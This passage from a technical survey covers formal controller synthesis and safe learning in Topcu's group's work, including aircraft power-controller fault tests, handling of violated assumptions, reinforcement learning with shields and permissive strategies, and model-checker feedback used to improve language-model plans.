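Here n is the position of the failed component's sensor in the reading order. In the worst case, the component fails just after the program has read its sensor. The program first finishes reading the remaining 4 − n sensors, then needs a full cycle to notice the fault and send the commands, and the relay then takes time to move. The maximum values were 20, 333.3 and 234.1 milliseconds, which gives:

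| Position of the sensor | Limit on time without power |
|---|---|
| First | 529 ms |
| Second | 470 ms |
| Third | 412 ms |
| Fourth | 353 ms |

The team then switched off the generator whose sensor came second. Over ten fault injections, the bus was without power for 333.9 milliseconds on average and 414.9 at most, within the limit of 470. These results are consistent with the limit but do not prove it, because the limit comes from measured maxima (with only 20 measurements for the cycles with a change) and the ten trials may not include the worst moment for a fault. The longest interruption was also more than eight times what is typically allowed on an aircraft.

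In simulations in Xu's thesis with a contactor delay of 20 milliseconds, the controller had to react within 45 milliseconds to keep the DC voltage from being out of range for more than 50 milliseconds. To speed up the hardware, Rogersten and colleagues proposed running the logic on microcontrollers and giving each side its own relay board, which would halve the time spent reading sensors.

### States with no successor

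The team also deliberately violated the assumption by making both rectifier units fail. The 16-state controller then entered a state with no outgoing transitions, because synthesis had not produced moves for a situation the assumption excluded. The whole system stopped working, including the AC side, where both generators were healthy and the buses could have stayed powered.

In the split version, only the DC controller had no next move after the same fault. The AC controller kept running because its states contained no information about rectifier units. The split would have helped much less if both generators had failed, since the DC side gets its power from the AC side. Topcu's 2013 slides, *Synthesis of software-based protocols for dynamically reconfigurable networks*, describe a test in which both transformers failed together and the controller could not assign new values to the contactors.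 The slides list sensing and hard timing constraints among the things the work had mostly ignored.

A controller that stops working after an assumption is violated still satisfies its formula. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, give the example of a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If one too many arrives, the synthesized system may stop serving all of them, even though it could have ignored the extra plane or responded slightly more slowly.

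### Choosing assumptions and tolerating violations

One response is to choose the assumptions more carefully. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) starts from an unrealizable specification and its counter-strategy, a strategy with which the environment can prevent any controller from meeting the specification. The algorithm looks for statements that are true in every run of the counter-strategy. The negation of such a statement is a candidate assumption, because an environment that satisfies the assumption cannot follow that counter-strategy.

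In their example, a lift serves three floors and may move up only if someone has pressed a button. The designer then adds a requirement that the lift visit every floor infinitely often. The environment can defeat this by never pressing a button. The algorithm produces three candidates:

- Someone always has a button pressed. This contradicts the existing assumption that no button is pressed at the start, so the algorithm discards it.
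- After every step without a pressed button, someone presses one.
- Someone presses a button infinitely often.

Either of the last two makes the specification realizable, and the last is the more reasonable demand on passengers. If one candidate is not enough, the algorithm computes a new counter-strategy and continues, up to a depth the designer sets.

Any result the algorithm returns is consistent with the existing assumptions and makes the specification realizable. For each counter-strategy, the candidates are also the weakest of their form for the variables the designer selected. But the search can fail even if a suitable assumption exists, and the algorithm cannot determine whether real passengers press buttons. When Xu and colleagues used the method on their split network, one candidate was that at least one generator on the left always works. That would have made the specification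 realizable by assuming away the fault they wanted to handle, so they chose the promise from the right half instead.

Rüdiger Ehlers and Topcu took another approach in 2014 and synthesized controllers that tolerate occasional violations of assumptions. They modify a GR(1) specification so that an ordinary GR(1) algorithm can find such a controller. The guarantee is called k-resilience. As Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues describe it, the controller satisfies its requirements as long as no more than k violations occur between violation-free periods long enough for it to recover. The designer can see which assumptions allow some violations and which allow none. If tolerating violations of one assumption means giving up tolerance for another, the method lists all the best trade-offs.

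The number of violations a controller can tolerate depends on the rest of the specification. In *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014), a robot must reach a goal region without hitting an obstacle. An automated analysis found that the controller could tolerate five violations, which was suspiciously many. Adding a missing guarantee to the specification reduced the number to one, as expected for a goal one cell away from the obstacle.

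This kind of resilience covers only assumptions that something never happens. If the environment is supposed to do something infinitely often, no finite observation can show that it has stopped, so there are no violations to count. k-resilience also guarantees nothing after more than k violations. In the aircraft network, a k-resilient controller still cannot supply power when every generator is off. If a bus is allowed to go without power for 50 milliseconds, its requirement may still be met during a very short loss of all generators, but not if the bus must never lose power.

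## From known models to systems that learn

For the driving planner and the aircraft controllers, the synthesis algorithm had a full list of states and of the moves the environment could make. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, does not fit this arrangement. The designer may not know how likely each outcome of an action is, or which behavior earns the most reward. The program's behavior also changes during training, so a proof about one version may not apply to the next. If the program is a neural network, its decisions depend on a very large number of numerical weights, so a model checker has no compact set of states to explore.

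### Why Topcu's group turned to learning

Topcu and his co-authors gave different reasons for using learning in different papers. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) deals with unknown probabilities. For example, a robot slips more on some kinds of ground than on others, and nobody can write down the probabilities for unknown terrain in advance. In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015), the concern is preferences. A specification can state fixed rules, such as never running a red light, but a human operator may have wishes that nobody considered during design.

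The most direct criticism of the earlier methods comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which Topcu wrote with Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues. They list several correct-by-construction methods, including Topcu's own receding horizon planner, and object that all of them need a faithful and precise abstraction of the physical environment. Such an abstraction is hard to obtain and makes the methods computationally intensive. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem, they write, but usually does not guarantee correctness. According to the 2023 monograph by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, formal methods can bound the behavior of a system that learns, and learning can overcome some limitations of formal methods.

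Judging by the dates, the aircraft hardware tests may have been another reason for the move to learning. In those tests, a controller stopped working because a fault violated its assumptions, and the first of these papers appeared a year later. But the papers do not present learning as a response to the tests. Topcu addressed violated assumptions directly in his work with Ehlers on resilience.

### Learning the probabilities

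Fu and Topcu treat the environment as random, whereas reactive synthesis treats it as hostile. Their model is a Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states and actions, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each next state. The robot observes its state and knows which actions it has, but not the probabilities. It has to find a controller whose chance of satisfying an LTL formula is close to the best possible.

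The robot counts where each action takes it and uses the counts to estimate the probability of each outcome. A state becomes "known" once the estimates for all its actions are accurate enough. The algorithm merges all the unknown states into one and treats reaching it as a success, then computes the best controller for this optimistic model. That controller either satisfies the formula with close to the highest possible probability or has a good chance of taking the robot into an unknown state, where it collects new data. The robot therefore needs no separate rule for when to explore.

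The main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final controller's chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the optimum. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in the number of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and a time horizon T. T must be long enough that the best controller's chance of success within T steps is close to its eventual chance. One third of ε covers the loss from looking only T steps ahead, and the rest covers errors in the estimated probabilities. T depends on probabilities the robot has yet to learn, so the designer has to estimate T or start with a small value and increase it.

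In an example with only eight states, learning with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 took 274,968 steps and produced an optimal controller. With ε = 0.05 it took 55,321 steps, and the controller was slightly worse from one state. Fu and Topcu also simulated a robot on a 10 × 10 grid with pavement, grass, gravel and sand. The robot had to visit three cells in order, repeatedly, and avoid unsafe ones. After 155,089 steps and about 27 minutes, the algorithm returned an optimal controller.

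This guarantee is weaker than that of reactive synthesis. The best possible chance of success may be low, and from the initial state of the eight-state example it is only about 22%. The theorem also covers only the final controller. To make every state known, the robot has to try every action in every state, including in the cells the specification tells it to avoid. The algorithm also sometimes restarts the robot in a random state, which is easy in simulation but difficult if a real robot has fallen into a ditch.

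### Learning within a permissive strategy

Wen and colleagues wanted the specification to hold during learning too. They returned to the two-player game and assumed that both players' moves are fully known and only the reward is unknown.

Ordinary synthesis can stop at one winning action for each situation. Wen and colleagues first compute a permissive strategy, which may allow several. Any choice among the allowed actions satisfies the specification, and the strategy includes the behavior of every winning controller that decides from the current state alone. A maximally permissive strategy also includes the behavior of winning controllers that use memory. Removing the actions that the permissive strategy does not allow leaves a smaller game that the learner cannot lose, so it can experiment freely.

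In the smaller game, the learner uses maximin Q-learning. For each state and action, it keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total future reward. After each move, it updates this estimate using the reward received and its estimates for the next state, assuming the environment will make the worst move for the learner. Later rewards count for less, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by 0.9 in the experiments. Under standard conditions, the method converges to the controller with the highest guaranteed reward.

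In the first experiment, two robots take turns on a square grid, and the controlled robot must never share a cell with the other one. The other robot has to move to a neighboring cell on each turn, while the controlled robot may also stay where it is. The permissive strategy forbids the controlled robot from ending a turn in a cell next to the other robot, which could then drive into it. The learner earns a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a position diagonal to the other robot, but it is not given this rule in advance.

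If the learner could earn 1 in every step, its total discounted reward would be 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. On a 4 × 4 grid, the learned values were 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, depending on how many steps the robot needed to reach a diagonal position. These equal the theoretical upper bounds, so the controller was optimal. Computing the permissive strategy took 0.2 seconds and learning took 16 seconds. On a 10 × 10 grid, the two stages took 5 and 13 minutes, and learning needed 15.6 million iterations.

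Wen and colleagues prove that the result is optimal for specifications that consist of a starting condition and rules for single steps. These specifications have a maximally permissive strategy, and the time to compute it grows linearly with the number of transitions and the length of the specification.

Requirements to do something eventually are harder. Suppose a robot earns a reward for every step it spends in one place but must eventually leave. Leaving after 1,000 steps earns more than leaving after 100, and both satisfy the specification, but staying forever violates it. A controller with finite memory cannot allow every finite delay while forbidding an endless one, so a permissive strategy has to exclude some good behavior. In the second experiment, the controlled robot also had to visit two corners infinitely often, provided the other robot kept visiting the remaining two. The learned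 rewards were lower than in the first experiment, although the robot could in principle have delayed each corner visit for any finite time.

The third experiment measures this loss on a 3 × 3 grid where the robot must visit either of two cells infinitely often. A permissive strategy without memory cannot let the robot linger anywhere else, because the robot could then linger forever. Wen and colleagues added a counter of the robot's moves since its last visit to either cell and required the count to stay below a limit. This requirement is stricter than the original, and a maximally permissive strategy exists for it.

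| Limit on the counter | Highest learned reward | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| No counter | 5.74 | 9.9 s |
| 4 | 8.09 | 9.7 s |
| 6 | 8.87 | 16.0 s |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27.3 s |
| 10 | 9.46 | 41.5 s |
| 14 | 9.70 | 83.9 s |
| 20 | 9.86 | 275.9 s |

Even a short counter recovers most of the lost reward. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 adds only 0.4 and makes learning take more than six times as long.

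### Shields

A permissive strategy requires a model of the whole game, and according to Alshiekh and colleagues, the 2015 method does not work with learners that use neural networks or other approximations. They solved both problems for safety requirements by adapting the shield, which Bloem and others had proposed in 2015. The adapted shield is a synthesized component that restricts or corrects the learner's actions. It requires a model only of what matters for safety, and it treats the learner as a black box.

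Their example is a 100-liter hot-water tank. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 liters flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 liter flows out per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, so the learner has to discover which levels keep it low.

To build the shield, an algorithm solves a safety game, in which the controller wins if it avoids the forbidden states forever. Suppose the water is at 94 liters and the valve is closed. If the learner opens the valve, up to 6 liters can flow in before it may close again, and the tank can reach its limit of 100. Opening the valve is therefore unsafe above 93 liters. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, and the tank can lose up to 3 liters in that time, so closing it is safe only at 4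 liters or more. The algorithm works out such consequences for all 602 states of the game and, in each state, keeps the actions that still let the controller win for any flows within their bounds.

The shield can use this list to offer the learner only safe actions, or to replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Replacing actions also works with a controller that has already finished training. But if the shield always corrects the learner's mistakes, the learner may never stop making them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

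Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system satisfies its safety specification as long as the real environment fits the abstraction. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far could cause a violation after that action, whatever the learner did next. In their clearest experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block, with a neural network choosing its heading. The shield took two seconds to compute and needed data only on which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

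The shield for the tank contains no probabilities and nothing about the heater, but its bounds on the flows have to be right. If a faulty valve let in 3 liters per second, opening it at 93 liters could raise the level to 102. The construction counts any departure from the abstraction as a win for the controller, so from then on the shield need not block anything. The aircraft controller had no next move in the same situation. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their method, but consider it unavoidable because without one there is no way to know which actions are unsafe in which state.

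Shields of this kind enforce only LTL requirements that something bad never happens. Such a requirement fails at a definite moment, and the shield can block the action that would make the failure unavoidable. A requirement such as □◇(robot in C1) does not fail at any definite moment, so a learner could choose a safe action in every step and never carry out its task. The shield's proof does not guarantee that the learner carries out the task, which depends on the reward.

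Other researchers have since worked on both limits. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about shields that also preserve "eventually" requirements, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines shields with learned models. Topcu and various co-authors extended shielding to groups of agents that learn together and to agents that observe only part of the state.

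### Model checkers as teachers for language models

In Topcu's more recent work, a language model often writes the controller. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), Yang, Bhatt and colleagues asked the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for instructions, such as the steps for turning right at a traffic light. Llama 2 then rephrased its answer in a fixed vocabulary of observations and actions, and an algorithm converted this into a small state machine. A model checker tested the state machine against 15 traffic rules in a road model that the researchers supplied.

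In one early answer, the car checks for traffic from the left, then checks for pedestrians, and then turns. The model checker found that while the car is checking for pedestrians, the light can turn red and another car can arrive from the left. The team ranked the answers in each pair by how many rules they satisfied and used about 3,000 pairs to adjust the model's weights so that it would favor the better answers. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to more than 90%.

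This is a measured improvement in the language model, but its next answer may still break a rule. A controller that passes all the checks is proven to satisfy the rules as written, but only for the supplied road model. One rule requires the car to eventually stop whenever there is a pedestrian, which a car can satisfy by stopping a minute later.

*VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) improves written instructions rather than model weights. One language model writes these instructions as a reusable "skill" for a robot, such as driving around an obstacle, and a second model uses the skill to write plans. If a plan breaks a rule, the first model receives the model checker's result as text and revises the skill. In tests with a ground robot and a quadcopter, the resulting plans reached 97.2% compliance with the formal specifications, with fewer than 100 training samples per skill.

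That figure is again a measurement. The proof for each plan that passes depends on code that translates sensor readings and commands into statements such as "person observed". A language model writes this code too, and nobody verifies it. The team reports that the generated code worked about as well as handwritten code, but acknowledges that a mistake in it can invalidate the guarantee.

Many rules exist only in ordinary language, which a model checker cannot process. In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) use a language model to judge whether a plan complies with such a rule, and then estimate how likely that judgment is to be correct. To make the estimate, they train a small network on plans for which a model checker has supplied the correct answer. The network places judgments that agree with the checker near one another, and the position of a new judgment determines its estimate.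 Predictions of compliance were more than 90% accurate in four driving and navigation settings.

The team calls the estimate a probabilistic guarantee, but it holds only if new cases resemble the examples used for calibration. It also doesn't measure how dangerous a plan is, because *RepV* counts a plan as "safe" if the language model and the model checker agree about it, even if they agree that it breaks the rule.

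Topcu's group also used calibration in a method for cooperating cars, which they introduced in *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025). Bhatt, Li and colleagues explained the method to a wider audience in September 2026 in *Neurosymbolic planning using natural language communication for cooperative autonomous vehicles*. Each car broadcasts its position and direction, selects the neighbors relevant to its route, and receives short descriptions from them, such as "pedestrian crossing behind bus". Each description comes with a confidence value. The method adjusts these values by conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers to make the stated confidence match the actual reliability. The car then gives more weight to messages that reduce its uncertainty.

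An off-the-shelf vision-language model takes the combined description as input and outputs a decision to merge, wait or yield. The team tested the method in a driving simulator on highway merges, city intersections and other scenes with blocked views. Calibration gives the confidence values statistical support, but there is no proof that the decision to merge is correct.
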